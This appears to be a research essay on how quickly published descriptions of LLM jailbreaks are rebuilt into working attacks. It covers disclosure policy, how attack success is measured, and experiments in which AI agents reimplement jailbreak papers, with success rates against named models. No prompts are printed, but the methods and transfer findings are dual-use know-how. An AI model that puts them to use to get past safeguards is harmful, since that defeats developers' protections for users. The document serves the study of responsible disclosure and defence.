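# How quickly abstract descriptions of jailbreaks are rebuilt into working attacks

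## What is being tested: descriptions, recipes and rebuild times

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to do what its safeguards exist to prevent. Chatbots normally refuse to help build weapons or break into computers, so an attacker changes the wording, framing or form of such a request until the model answers. Jailbreaks that share one idea, whatever their wording, belong to the same attack class. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests, while a narrow one works in a single area, such as hacking.

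People who discover a jailbreak often publish a description of it but withhold the recipe, meaning the prompts, code or exact steps that let a reader run the attack without working anything out. How much protection this gives depends on how quickly someone else can rebuild a working attack from the description.

Developers defend a model in two main ways. Safety training changes the model itself by showing it harmful requests and rewarding it for refusing. A classifier is a separate model that monitors the conversation and blocks whatever it flags as harmful. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a February 2026 post by the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests models by attacking them), reports that jailbreaks against a model's own refusals are much easier to develop than attacks on classifiers. In more than 3,700 hours of human attempts against Anthropic's classifier system, only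 one attack had fully succeeded. So an attack "works" only against a particular model with particular defences, and one that beats a model with no classifier may fail on the same model behind one.

### The assumption

Partial publication rests on the assumption that publishing an attack class without a recipe helps defenders a lot and attackers only a little. Researchers seldom argue for this at length, and mostly state it in a sentence or two of an ethics section. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026), the technical paper behind the UK AISI post, omits parts of the algorithm and all code and attack strings, on the grounds that reproducing the attack on a real system would then take "substantial additional research and development effort". *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of how refusals hold up over long conversations, names the general framings that succeeded, because earlier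 papers had already documented them, but withholds the exact wording because it could help attackers.

Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, base a publication rule on the same idea. Their test is whether a release merely documents a weakness or materially reduces the effort, expertise or resources that an attacker needs. They therefore publish broad attack categories and withhold prompts, templates, transformation procedures and code. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, propose a similar line in the confidentiality agreements that developers ask testers to sign. The agreements would cover full prompts and harmful outputs, but researchers could describe their work "at a high level" once the developer had fixed the problem or an agreed period had ended. That proposal depends less on the assumption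 than the *ADVERSA* policy does, since a fix may already be in place when the description appears. *ADVERSA* was published without telling any developer beforehand, on the grounds that the class was public knowledge.

There are two arguments that an abstract description of a jailbreak does little harm. The first is that attackers cannot do much with it, and the second is that they already know what it says. Rebuilding an attack from the description can test only the first. The second is old. Blaze's *Is it harmful to discuss security vulnerabilities?* quotes a nineteenth-century locksmith who rejected the idea that openly discussing weak locks teaches dishonesty, because "rogues are very keen in their profession". If he was right, withholding the recipe may not achieve much either.

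The benefit to defenders needs separate evidence. A developer who received a private report already has the recipe, so a public description mainly helps everyone else who runs or studies such systems. Defenders can use UK AISI's advice, for example, to look for suspicious patterns across many interactions as well as within single ones, without seeing any attack strings.

### Five levels of detail

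A "description" of a jailbreak can be anything from a bare warning to a complete method. The scale below divides this range into five levels, with a lock as an analogy.

| Level | What the publication gives | The same for a lock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A weakness exists | "Someone has opened this make of lock without its key." |
| 2 | The name of the attack class | "They picked it." |
| 3 | The mechanism | "The parts fit loosely, so a picker can set the pins one at a time." |
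| 4 | The full method, without code | Complete written instructions, but no tools |
| 5 | Prompts or code | A ready-cut key |

An "abstract description" means level 2 or level 3.

Software security has a clear example of level 1. Since July 2025, Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, has announced each finding within about a week of reporting it to the vendor. Willis (2025) called the policy "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". The team's running list, *Reporting Transparency*, gives the vendor, the product, the report date and the date the 90-day deadline expires. The November 2026 list showed that Apple had received a report about its image frameworks on October 30, but did not describe the flaw.

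One source for levels 2 and 3 is a notice from CERT/CC, a US centre that has coordinated the reporting of software flaws since 1988. The notice's overview covers two jailbreaks that worked on several companies' models, naming the idea behind each and explaining in general terms how it leads a model past its guardrails. In 2025, researchers found that harmful requests written in verse got past many models. They also named the class of attack and withheld the poems.

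Matt Blaze's work on physical locks is an example of level 4. In 2002 Blaze, then at AT&T Labs, published a way to make a master key for a whole building. *To Tell or Not to Tell* (Fisher, 2003) reported that the method required one ordinary key, access to the lock it fitted, a few blank keys and a metal file. Blaze supplied no tool, but a reader hardly needed one. Some jailbreak papers are harder to place on the scale. The UK AISI paper explains its mechanism and much of its method but leaves deliberate gaps, so it falls somewhere between levels 3 and 4.

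### When an attack counts as working

Researchers usually express the strength of a jailbreak as an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers when the attack is applied. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out the parts of the measurement. There is a set of harmful requests, a target model, and a judge, either a person or another model, who marks each response as a success or a failure. In the simplest version the tester applies the attack once to each request:

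attack success rate = responses judged successful ÷ requests tried

Each part can change the result, and the number of tries can change it greatly. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison in which one method got 392 tries per request and the other got one. A request that succeeds once in a hundred tries will succeed at least once in 392 with probability 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. They also sent 160 requests, with no jailbreak, to an older Meta model, Llama 2 7B Chat, and drew fifty answers to each with the randomness turned up. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. In an earlier study that drew one answer per request, the figure was 31%.

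Then there is the judge. If the true success rate is α, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the measured rate will on average be

(share of real successes the judge catches) × α + (share of failures it wrongly flags) × (1 − α)

Suppose a judge catches nine successes in ten and wrongly counts one failure in ten as a success. An attack that works on 10% of requests then scores 18%, and half of that score comes from false alarms. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, ran six common automated judges on the same human-labelled answers and found that they define success differently. One accepts incomplete or fictionalised help, while another rates how specific and convincing the answer is. On a set of answers with the outright refusals removed, the judge from one popular benchmark agreed with the human labels 85.5% of the time, yet about a third of the answers it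 counted as successes were failures.

Maple and colleagues report a judge that missed 16.4% of harmful responses and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. Under the formula above, such a judge could not produce an average rate below 37.9%, yet their overall rate under attack was 18.65%. The judge's error rates on the human-labelled answers evidently differ from those on the full benchmark, so simple arithmetic cannot correct the published figure. With no attack applied, the same models gave unsafe answers to 11.08% of the requests. Subtracting this baseline from the rate under attack gives the increase that can be credited to the attack.

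A rebuilt attack that scores below the original may still be a faithful copy that faced a stricter test. Maple and colleagues could not always reproduce published success rates. Their explanations include differing definitions of success, newer models that resist older attacks, and attacks tuned to one model that transfer poorly to others. A fair comparison uses the same requests, target model, number of tries and judge for both versions.

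### Which clock

The same attack can have several correct rebuild times, depending on when timing starts. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a system of AI agents that turns jailbreak papers into running code in an average of 28.2 minutes per attack. They also note that engineers who add new attacks to test suites by hand do so weeks or months after publication. The 28.2 minutes are counted from when work begins, while the weeks or months are counted from publication and include time when nobody was working on the attack. Only part of the gap is therefore a difference in speed.

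The end point is just as unsettled. The clock can stop at the first success, which may be one lucky answer out of hundreds, or when the attack works reliably. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the non-profit FAR.AI, uses the stricter end point and measures how much money an attacker must spend to reliably jailbreak each of four leading models. Criminal use is the end point that matters most to the public and the hardest to put a date on. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. They do not trace either case to a particular publication, so neither provides a rebuild time.

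Hours worked can also differ from calendar time. Ten hours of work may take one long day or a month of evenings, and software agents can work on many attacks at once. Hours worked are the better measure of how much difficulty a description removes, but whether a rebuilt attack arrives before the developer's fix depends on calendar time.

A rebuild time means little without knowing how long the attacker would have needed with no description. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reported that the time UK AISI's expert testers needed to find a jailbreak for some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. If a model can be jailbroken in 10 minutes, even a perfect description can save an expert only those 10 minutes, whereas for a well-defended model it might save months. UK AISI's own attack took months of research and development, and a researcher at a leading company needed several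 weeks to reproduce it with UK AISI's help. That looks like a real saving, but the rebuild was far from instant, and UK AISI's help makes this case a poor guide to what a stranger could do with the public paper alone.

### Rebuilding, copying and independent discovery

Someone who has a working attack after a description appears may have rebuilt it from that description, copied a recipe released elsewhere, or found the attack without reading about it. Only the first possibility counts against the assumption.

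An experiment meant to test rebuilding may partly measure copying. Of the 30 attacks that Fang and colleagues reproduced, 22 had official code, which their agents could consult where a paper was unclear. The agents reproduced the other eight from the papers' text alone, but even these may include copied material, because papers often print their prompt templates and the system extracts them word for word. Even when an AI model is given only an abstract, its training data may have included the full recipe.

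Different people now often find the same software bug independently. Willison (2026) reproduced a comment by Willy Tarreau, who leads development of the HAProxy server software, saying that reports to the Linux kernel's security list had risen from two or three a week about two years earlier to between five and ten a day. Tarreau said that different people were now finding the same bug every day, which had never happened before. Bagnall (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, estimated that perhaps a third of the valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing program, are reported more than once, and added that language models also make it easier to build an attack from a patch or an announcement. Because the same tools speed up both rebuilding and independent discovery, dates alone are not enough to tell the two apart. These figures are for bugs in source code, which anyone can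 search with similar tools, and jailbreaks may behave differently. Still, they are a reason for caution before concluding that an attack was rebuilt from a description that appeared a few days earlier.

Evidence on rebuild times comes from several kinds of sources, each with limits. In a controlled experiment, the researcher chooses what the rebuilder reads and when the clock starts. This can isolate rebuilding and measure the hours worked, but it cannot show whether anyone outside the laboratory would have attempted it. Case reports give calendar time under real conditions but usually leave unclear what the second party had read. Observing forums and chat groups mostly detects copying, because a pasted prompt is easier to recognise than a rebuilt one. Software security and cryptography offer decades of dated disclosures and attacks, but the analogy is imperfect because a vendor can often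 fully repair a specific bug, while a developer who blocks one wording of a jailbreak may leave the rest of its class working.

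## Theory: when a description is enough

### Ideas and data

Partial publication is an attempt to separate two dangers that the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) names in *Information Hazards*. A "data hazard" is the danger from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An "idea hazard" is the danger from a general idea, even without a detailed specification. Bostrom writes that the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb may be all that "a suitably prepared developer" needs, because "the details can be figured out". The name and mechanism of an attack class (levels 2 and 3 of the scale) are ideas in this sense, while prompts and code (level 5) are data. A researcher who publishes the class and withholds the prompts is assuming that most of the danger lies in the data.

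Publishing a description while withholding the details seems reasonable for a pathogen, since nobody can work out a genome from the idea of a disease. It seems much weaker as a safeguard for an attack written in ordinary language, because many prompts can express the same idea and a reader who understands it can write another. Withholding the attack text is more effective when a computer program found it by trying thousands of variations. A reader who understands how the program works still doesn't know what it found, and would have to rebuild the program and run it.

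Bostrom also describes an attention hazard. An adversary with countless options faces a long search for the best one, so pointing to a potent idea can raise the risk even if the idea is already public. This weakens the argument in *ADVERSA* for naming framings that were already public. Attackers could already have read about those framings, but the paper also revealed that they still worked on the models it tested. Maple and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with benchmarks, whose results may show attackers which systems are vulnerable and which attack classes are effective. Secrecy can backfire too, since an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may conclude that it is valuable. Bostrom's typology lists ways a description could help an attacker, but it gives no evidence that one does, and it does not estimate how common or serious any of these hazards are.

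### Who gains from publication

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask when publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders. They wrote after OpenAI delayed releasing the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2 and two master's students built their own version to show that partial publication was futile.

Publication adds little if attackers would have had the knowledge anyway, a condition Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession. Attackers might discover the attack themselves, hear of it from one another or read it in somebody else's paper. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) defends the release of a jailbreak benchmark this way, arguing that the code for most jailbreaks is already open source, so malicious users have the means. Shevlane and Dafoe would not let researchers count other researchers'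 publications when deciding whether to publish, because anyone could use them as an excuse. They would have each researcher ask what the whole field should decide.

People are likely to discover simple attacks independently, but less likely to discover complicated ones. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) found that real jailbreak attempts were no more complex than ordinary conversations, even in communities devoted to jailbreaking. It concludes that academic research may be the only source of novel, highly complex attacks, which makes publishing them more hazardous. However, a text's complexity is an imperfect measure of how hard it was to invent, since a short, plain message can contain a clever idea.

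Attackers must also be able to use what they read. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether attackers will notice and understand the publication, how much more knowledge and money they would need, and whether they can use defensive knowledge to attack. A detailed account of a filter, for example, can show an attacker what to avoid. The people who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Code mainly helps the less capable, because experts can reconstruct it from the paper, while the insight mainly helps people who could almost have come up with it themselves. By this reasoning, the riskiest description is of a jailbreak that was hard to invent but is easy to use once explained, because almost everyone falls into the zone.

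How much publication helps defenders depends on whether they already knew of the problem, whether publication brings more people to work on it, whether a good solution exists, and how easily that solution spreads. Software does well on the last two. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. The master-key attack that Blaze published was harder to fix, because the only complete remedy was to replace the locking systems building by building.

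A jailbreak can resemble either case. When a model runs on its developer's servers, one change protects every user, although it may stop only some versions of the attack. A model that people have downloaded is more like the locks. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication harms security on balance in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. But they were thinking mainly of misuse that exploits social habits, such as imitating a chief executive's voice on the phone, which nobody can patch. Their conclusion applies less clearly to jailbreaks of hosted models.

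### Why jailbreaks might be easy to rebuild

The argument that a description is enough rests on four premises, and each has a weak point.

A description of a jailbreak is in the same language as the jailbreak itself, except when the attack depends on a search program. Attacks on image-recognition systems took considerable technical skill, whereas a chatbot attacker can work entirely in everyday language. *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) interviewed 28 people who attacked language models, among them professors, an artist and someone who handled inventory at a weed farm. It also summarises *Don't Listen To Me* (2024), a user study with 92 participants, in which people without computing training or expertise in language models could jailbreak them effectively. Skill still mattered, as participants who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking higher tended to succeed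 more often.

A failed message takes seconds and costs perhaps a fraction of a cent, though the attacker can lose the account if the developer notices the pattern.

The attacker sees at once whether the model answered, but someone who lacks the expertise to check a dangerous answer may not know whether it is correct. When a classifier simply blocks a message, the attacker learns little about how close the attempt came.

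An attacker can have another model write the jailbreak. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) cites a method in which an attacker model writes and refines jailbreaks for a target model without human input. It also cites an automated method that had a success rate above 90% against older models, including Llama 2, even from weak starting material. Such methods remove much of the labour if the attacker has a model that will comply.

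Given these premises, rebuilding an attack is a search with quick feedback. Suppose that a share *p* of the messages fitting a description would work, and that each try is independent. The attacker then needs 1/*p* tries on average. At half a minute per try, that takes 25 minutes if one message in fifty works, and almost a year of continuous trying if one in a million does. A good description raises *p* by narrowing the search to messages more likely to work. Even when each try is quick, then, the speed of rebuilding depends mainly on how common working messages are among those that fit the description.

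### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

The opposing argument is that written accounts leave out much of what makes a technique work. The chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the concept of tacit knowledge by remarking that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people who can ride a bicycle could not explain how.

Some of the best-known evidence on whether a description is enough comes from nuclear weapons programmes. *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996), which includes an essay written with Graham Spinardi, examines what happened when countries tried to copy an existing bomb. Soviet scientists had a detailed diagram and description from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but they still took four years, slightly longer than the original American project. Britain took five, even though some of its scientists had worked on the American bomb. Pakistan reportedly received a proven design from China and still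 needed several years to master part of it. One American official reportedly compared the design to a cookbook, which does not guarantee that a beginner's first cake will succeed.

These durations overstate the role of tacit knowledge. MacKenzie and Spinardi point out that the countries also had to produce the nuclear material, and that nobody knows how long the design work alone would have taken. Designing a weapon on paper seems to have been much easier than building one. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes a secret experiment in which Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, asked three young physicists to design a weapon with access only to unclassified technology. The physicists were chosen for their ignorance of the subject.

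A jailbreak is closer to the paper design, because once someone has written the text there is nothing left to build. Jailbreakers can also practice faster, running hundreds of tests in a day when a weapons designer might wait months for one. Still, Inie and colleagues found that attacking models depended heavily on teamwork and what they called an "alchemist mindset", and they asked interviewees for live demonstrations to uncover tacit knowledge. A newcomer with the same description may not know which variation to try next or when to give up.

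Tacit knowledge can also be built into a tool. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA that once required a technician with "golden hands" and now runs on a machine any laboratory can buy. Attack software could similarly reduce the skill needed for jailbreaking, and AI models may supply some of the skill a user lacks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. How much this helps someone at a laboratory bench is disputed. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes limited tacit knowledge as a significant barrier for non-experts, but also reports an analysis that considers such barriers overstated. Jailbreaking involves no bench work, so a model's advice should help more with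 it.

Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge probably would not stop a weapons programme, but would make it slower, costlier and more prone to early failure. If the same is true of jailbreaks, withholding the recipe delays attackers, and the value of that delay depends on what happens during it.

### How much time withholding buys

Schneier (2000), in *Crypto-Gram*, described a "window of exposure" that stays open until the vendor has issued a patch and users have installed it. The size of the window depends on how many people can exploit the flaw as well as on how long it lasts. For a single attacker, a simple version is:

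period of exposure = max(0, fix time − rebuild time)

Here the time to rebuild the attack and the time to fix it are both measured from when the description appears, which is also when the developer learns of the attack. The fix must stop the rebuilt attack as well as the original wording. The numbers in the table below are illustrative, and a published recipe has a rebuild time of zero.

| Fix time | Recipe published | Rebuild takes 1 day | Rebuild takes 10 days | Rebuild takes 60 days |
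|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 2 days exposed | 1 day | 0 | 0 |
| 30 days | 30 days exposed | 29 days | 20 days | 0 |
| Never (downloaded model) | No end | No end, from day 1 | No end, from day 10 | No end, from day 60 |

If rebuilding an attack takes ten days, withholding the recipe prevents any exposure when the fix takes two days, but still leaves twenty days of exposure when the fix takes thirty. Whether the shorter exposure is an improvement depends on the harm. A criminal who needs the model's help every day loses ten days of business. Someone who wants one set of dangerous instructions needs only one successful day, so the delay achieves nothing unless the fix arrives first. No delay is long enough for a downloaded model, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

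The formula also shows why warning the developer early can matter more than withholding the recipe. If the developer needs thirty days to fix the flaw and gets thirty days' notice before publication, exposure is zero even if the full recipe is published.

Withholding a recipe can also help by reducing the number of attackers. Suppose 1,000 people want to use an attack and the fix takes thirty days. If the recipe is public, they have 30,000 attacker-days in total. If only fifty can rebuild the attack from a description, and each takes ten days, the total falls to 1,000. But if one of the fifty posts a working recipe on day 12, the other 950 people gain eighteen days each and the total rises to 18,100. This reduction in attackers can still make it worthwhile to withhold a recipe for attacking a downloaded model, but only while everyone who rebuilds the attack keeps it private.

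### What the theory predicts

If a large share of the messages that fit a description work, people should be able to rebuild simple attacks from the description alone within hours, and releasing the original prompts should make little difference to their success. If competent people repeatedly failed despite having a clear explanation of the mechanism, that would be evidence against this prediction.

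Complex attacks should be harder than simple ones to rebuild from a description. Readers should fail, take weeks or produce weaker versions, and the number of people able to attack should rise sharply when somebody releases code. Schneier expected a similar jump in the number of people able to attack conventional software once an automatic tool appeared. If readers rebuild complex attacks as easily as simple ones, either tacit knowledge matters less than the history of weapons suggests, or readers now get it from AI models.

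News that an attack exists may prompt people to search for it. The Soviet Union moved from a modest research effort to an all-out programme after the American atomic bombs showed that the task was possible, although it also felt threatened. MacKenzie notes that Britain's successful test in 1952 weakened the French belief that only a superpower could build a bomb. If jailbreaks follow the same pattern, even a level 1 announcement should lead more people to look for the attack, and some should find it sooner. The effect should be weakest where everyone already assumes that a model can be broken, because they learn little from the announcement.

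## Experiments that rebuild jailbreaks from full papers

A full research paper explains the whole method (level 4) and often prints the prompts or links to the code (level 5). Experiments on full papers can therefore show how quickly software rebuilds an attack when authors withhold very little, and how much protection remains when they withhold only the code. Because a full paper reveals far more than an abstract description, these experiments cannot show that a one-paragraph description is enough to rebuild an attack.

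The main evidence comes from Jailbreak Foundry, a system that Fang and colleagues described in a February 2026 paper and revised in July. They built it to keep safety benchmarks up to date, not to measure the risk of publication. Their 30 attacks come from 26 papers dated between October 2023 and December 2025.

### Planner, coder and auditor

Three AI agents divide the work. The planner reads the paper, appendices included, and writes a specification that lists every step, setting and printed template. The coder turns the specification into a program and keeps fixing it until it runs without errors on at least one request. The auditor then compares the program with the specification line by line, without running it, and reports anything missing or different. The coder fixes any discrepancies, and the auditor checks the program again.

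The auditor is strict because a small mistake in wording or order can change how well a jailbreak works without causing a visible error. Fang and colleagues limit the number of rounds because later rounds brought diminishing returns, and no attack went beyond five rounds.

Only the planner reads the paper. The coder and auditor work from the planner's specification, plus the original code if it was released. In the standard set-up, the planner was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the coder was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the auditor was OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex, and the attacks they built targeted other commercial models.

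The system then runs the finished program under the original paper's conditions, with the same kind of requests, target model and settings and, where practical, the same judge. If the success rate is more than ten points below the published one, a longer-running agent, Claude Code, does an extra refinement pass. It looks for differences that could explain the shortfall and makes a narrow repair, which the system keeps only if the result is no worse. Six of the 30 attacks went through this pass, and five improved. The average shortfall across the six fell from 16.2 points to 7.6.

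The repair applies only to attacks that score far too low, not to those that score far too high. This makes sense for anyone who wants strong attacks, but it raises the average score.

### Where the half hour goes

The runs took a mean of 28.2 minutes per attack and a median of 25.0, ranging from 3 to 96, and 82% finished within an hour. Planning took about four minutes, each audit about three, and coding around twenty. Most of the coding time went to running tests, which can include waiting for a target model to respond. The agents spent much less time interpreting the paper than checking that their program ran.

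These figures cover writing and checking the program. Measuring its success rate on a full set of requests takes longer, and so does a refinement pass. The figures therefore give the time needed to produce a program that runs, which is easier than producing an attack that works reliably.

The 28.2-minute average also combines attacks with and without official code. Attacks rebuilt from text alone needed 4.0 audit rounds on average, and attacks with code needed 3.0. Since each audit took three minutes, plus time for the coder's revisions, working without code probably added minutes rather than hours.

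Rebuilding an attack also probably cost only a few dollars. In a sample of 12 attacks, each rebuild used an average of 3.86 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Of these, 3.24 million came from a cache, which providers usually bill at a steep discount.

Jailbreaks can be rebuilt quickly partly because they usually need little new code. Most jailbreak programs wrap a small piece of original logic in the same routine, which sends a request, reads the answer and has a judge score it. Fang and colleagues wrote that routine once, as a shared library that supplied an average of 82.5% of the code behind each attack. The logic specific to the attack took 18 lines in one case and 810 in another. They argue that general-purpose agents for turning papers into code often fail at this task without such a library. An attacker would need one too, but Fang and colleagues have published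 theirs.

### How close the copies came

Across all 30 attacks, the rebuilt versions had almost exactly the same average success rate as the originals. When the attacks are split by whether the agents had official code, the rebuilt versions averaged slightly higher in one group and slightly lower in the other. Three of the differences printed in the paper do not match the success rates beside them, so the averages below are calculated from the rates.

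| What the agents had | Attacks | Published rate | Rebuilt rate | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper and official code | 22 | 81.82% | 83.79% | +1.97 |
| Paper text only | 8 | 90.04% | 85.59% | −4.45 |
| All | 30 | 84.01% | 84.27% | +0.26 |

The average difference was near zero partly because high and low results cancelled out. Individual attacks ranged from 16 points below the published rate to 20 points above it, and the typical gap in either direction was 5.9 points (5.7 using the printed differences). The one-sided refinement pass also contributed by raising the overall average by about two points.

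Four rebuilt attacks beat the originals by more than 13 points. The agents had changed something that mattered in these attacks, such as how the program retries after an invalid attempt, so the copies are not strictly faithful. They are still evidence that withholding a recipe may not prevent misuse.

The eight attacks rebuilt from text alone are the more important group here. Even the weakest of them worked on 75% of requests. On average, they fell short of the originals by about 4.5 points, but this figure is uncertain with only eight attacks. If they were a random sample, the true shortfall could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 9 points. In three of the eight, human judges had scored the original attack and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, scored the copy. The change of judge does not explain the shortfall, because the other five fell short by 5.5 points on average.

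So withholding the code did little to stop these eight attacks from working once their papers had explained the methods in full. Code may still matter for other attacks. The attacks weren't assigned to the two groups at random, and researchers may be less likely to release code when a method is simple enough to follow without it.

Some papers print their prompt templates, so rebuilding an attack from a paper that withheld both code and prompts would be harder for the agents than the table suggests.

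The agents may also have known some of the attacks from their training data. The two oldest text-only attacks, from May 2024, came within about a point of their published rates, while the six from 2025 fell short by an average of 6.0 points. This pattern would fit agents remembering older work, but it is weak evidence because the two old attacks are variants from the same paper, which may have been unusually clear.

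Besides measuring success rates, Fang and colleagues compared four rebuilt attacks with the original code, scoring each on eight criteria such as the order of steps and the rule for stopping. The scores ranged from 12 to 16 out of 16, and none of the deductions involved a change to the attack's basic mechanism. All four attacks had official code. When an attack is rebuilt from text alone, there is no original program to inspect, so a similar success rate is the only evidence that the agents rebuilt the same attack.

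To compare their results with those in the original papers, the researchers had to attack the same models. In 28 of the 30 cases that meant GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2023 and 2024. The close match shows that the agents could reproduce attacks on those models, but not that the attacks still work on newer ones.

### What the code adds

A second experiment gives a better estimate of how much the official code helps. Fang and colleagues rebuilt each of five attacks twice, once from the paper's text alone and once from both the text and the code. The average success rate was 66.5% from text alone and 86.3% with the code. The original papers had reported an average of 77.0%.

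The gain varied enormously, and it tended to grow with the size of the program:

| Attack | Lines of code in the rebuilt version | Published rate | Rebuilt from text | Rebuilt with code | Gain from code in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, template-based | 118 | 87.1% | 90.7% | 96.0% | 5.3 |
| Older baseline | 501 | 82.1% | 81.8% | 87.0% | 5.2 |
| Multi-part, first variant | 665 | 48.0% | 54.3% | 64.4% | 10.1 |
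| Multi-part, second variant | 665 | 68.0% | 53.2% | 88.0% | 34.8 |
| Most complex, several turns | 1,385 | 100.0% | 51.4% | 100.0% | 48.6 |

Most of the text-only rates in this table are the with-code rate minus the reported gain. The individual figures may be off by a few points, because the five gains average 20.8 points, while the paper reports an average of 19.8.

Three of the five attacks came within a percentage point of their published success rates, or exceeded them, when rebuilt without any code. The other two accounted for nearly all of the drop in success rates. According to Fang and colleagues, the code mainly specified low-level details, such as default settings and the exact format of an answer, and added no new ideas. These details resemble the tacit knowledge that MacKenzie and Spinardi found in weapons programmes, except that they had been written down, in the code rather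 than the paper.

The average gain of about 20 points probably overstates how much code helps with a typical jailbreak. The researchers chose recent methods, the attacks whose rebuilt versions most exceeded their published rates, and one older baseline. Attacks that did unusually well with code available are likely to score lower without it.

In theory, complex attacks should be harder to rebuild, and releasing code should make a larger difference to them than to simple ones. The five results fit that prediction, but the size of the effect is less reassuring. Even the most complex attack, rebuilt without code, still worked on about half of the requests. Withholding the code would have hampered a criminal who needed a dependable tool much more than somebody with a single question.

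Further tests suggest that the quality of the written account also matters. Fang and colleagues replaced one agent at a time with Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, and repeated the rebuild on three attacks. Replacing the coder or the auditor usually made a modest difference. Replacing the planner cut the success rate of the most complex attack from 100% to 46% and of a medium one from 72.4% to 54.0%. The success rate of a simple attack, rebuilt from text alone, rose from 79.2% to 82.0%.

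When the researchers removed the planner, the most complex attack still reached 94%, so a poor specification was worse than none. Because the coder normally works from the specification rather than the paper, this experiment is the closest the study comes to varying the description while keeping the attack the same. A simple attack still worked when built from a faulty specification, but a complex one did much worse. Each combination was run only once, so a difference of a few points could be chance, but a drop of 54 points is hard to explain that way.

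The result for the simple attack matters because a commercial provider can refuse to help with a rebuild or close the customer's account, but can do neither when the model runs on the attacker's own computer. The test replaced only one role at a time, so it does not prove that downloadable models could do the whole job, but the planner was the role that depended most on model quality.

### Results on ten target models

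The researchers then ran all 30 rebuilt attacks against ten target models. Every test used requests from AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful instructions, and GPT-4o as the judge. Twenty of the attacks worked on at least half of the requests for six or more models, and thirteen worked on at least 70% of the requests for six or more models.

The averages for individual models differed much more. GPT-OSS-120B, in the last row, is a model OpenAI released for anyone to download in August 2025.

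| Target model | Average success rate | Range across the 30 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 78.8% | 50% to 100% |
| GPT-4o | 74.5% | not given here |
| Qwen3-14B | 71.4% | not given here |
| GPT-5.1 | 29.5% | 0% to 94% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9.1% | 0% to 82% |

A rebuilt attack can therefore closely match the original and still fail completely against a particular model. Of the 30 rebuilt attacks, 6 failed completely on GPT-5.1 and 15 on GPT-OSS-120B. One worked on every request sent to Qwen3-14B but on none sent to GPT-OSS-120B.

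The judge, GPT-4o, probably did not often mistake refusals for successes, or some of those zero scores would have been higher. It could still have given too much credit to vague or incorrect answers, which are harder to recognise than refusals.

The newer models' low average success rates understate the risk, because an attacker can rebuild every attack and keep the one that works best. At 28.2 minutes each, agents could rebuild all 30 one after another in about 14 hours. The best attack on GPT-5.1 succeeded on 94% of requests. On GPT-OSS-120B, only five attacks reached 20%, but the strongest reached 82%.

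These experiments cover a limited range of attacks and defences. Fang and colleagues included only papers that reported results on AdvBench or a similar benchmark, JailbreakBench, and excluded attacks that use images or need access to a model's internal workings. They left testing separate defences for future work. The results provide little evidence about attacks on the kind of classifier that, according to UK AISI, resisted thousands of hours of human effort. They also don't cover any model released in 2026.

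### How far agents have moved since

The agents in these experiments date from late 2025. The usual measure of progress since then is the time horizon devised by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes about half the time. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, so they are reasonably similar to building an attack program.

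*AI Doubling Rate*, a course page that tabulates METR's results, lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 2.0 hours and GPT-5.1 Codex at 2.9. Early in 2026 METR's estimate for the newer Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, as Cotra reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found that progress was still rapid but was getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months as the doubling time in METR's original results. At that rate, the horizon grows eightfold in a year:

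2^(12 ÷ 4) = 8

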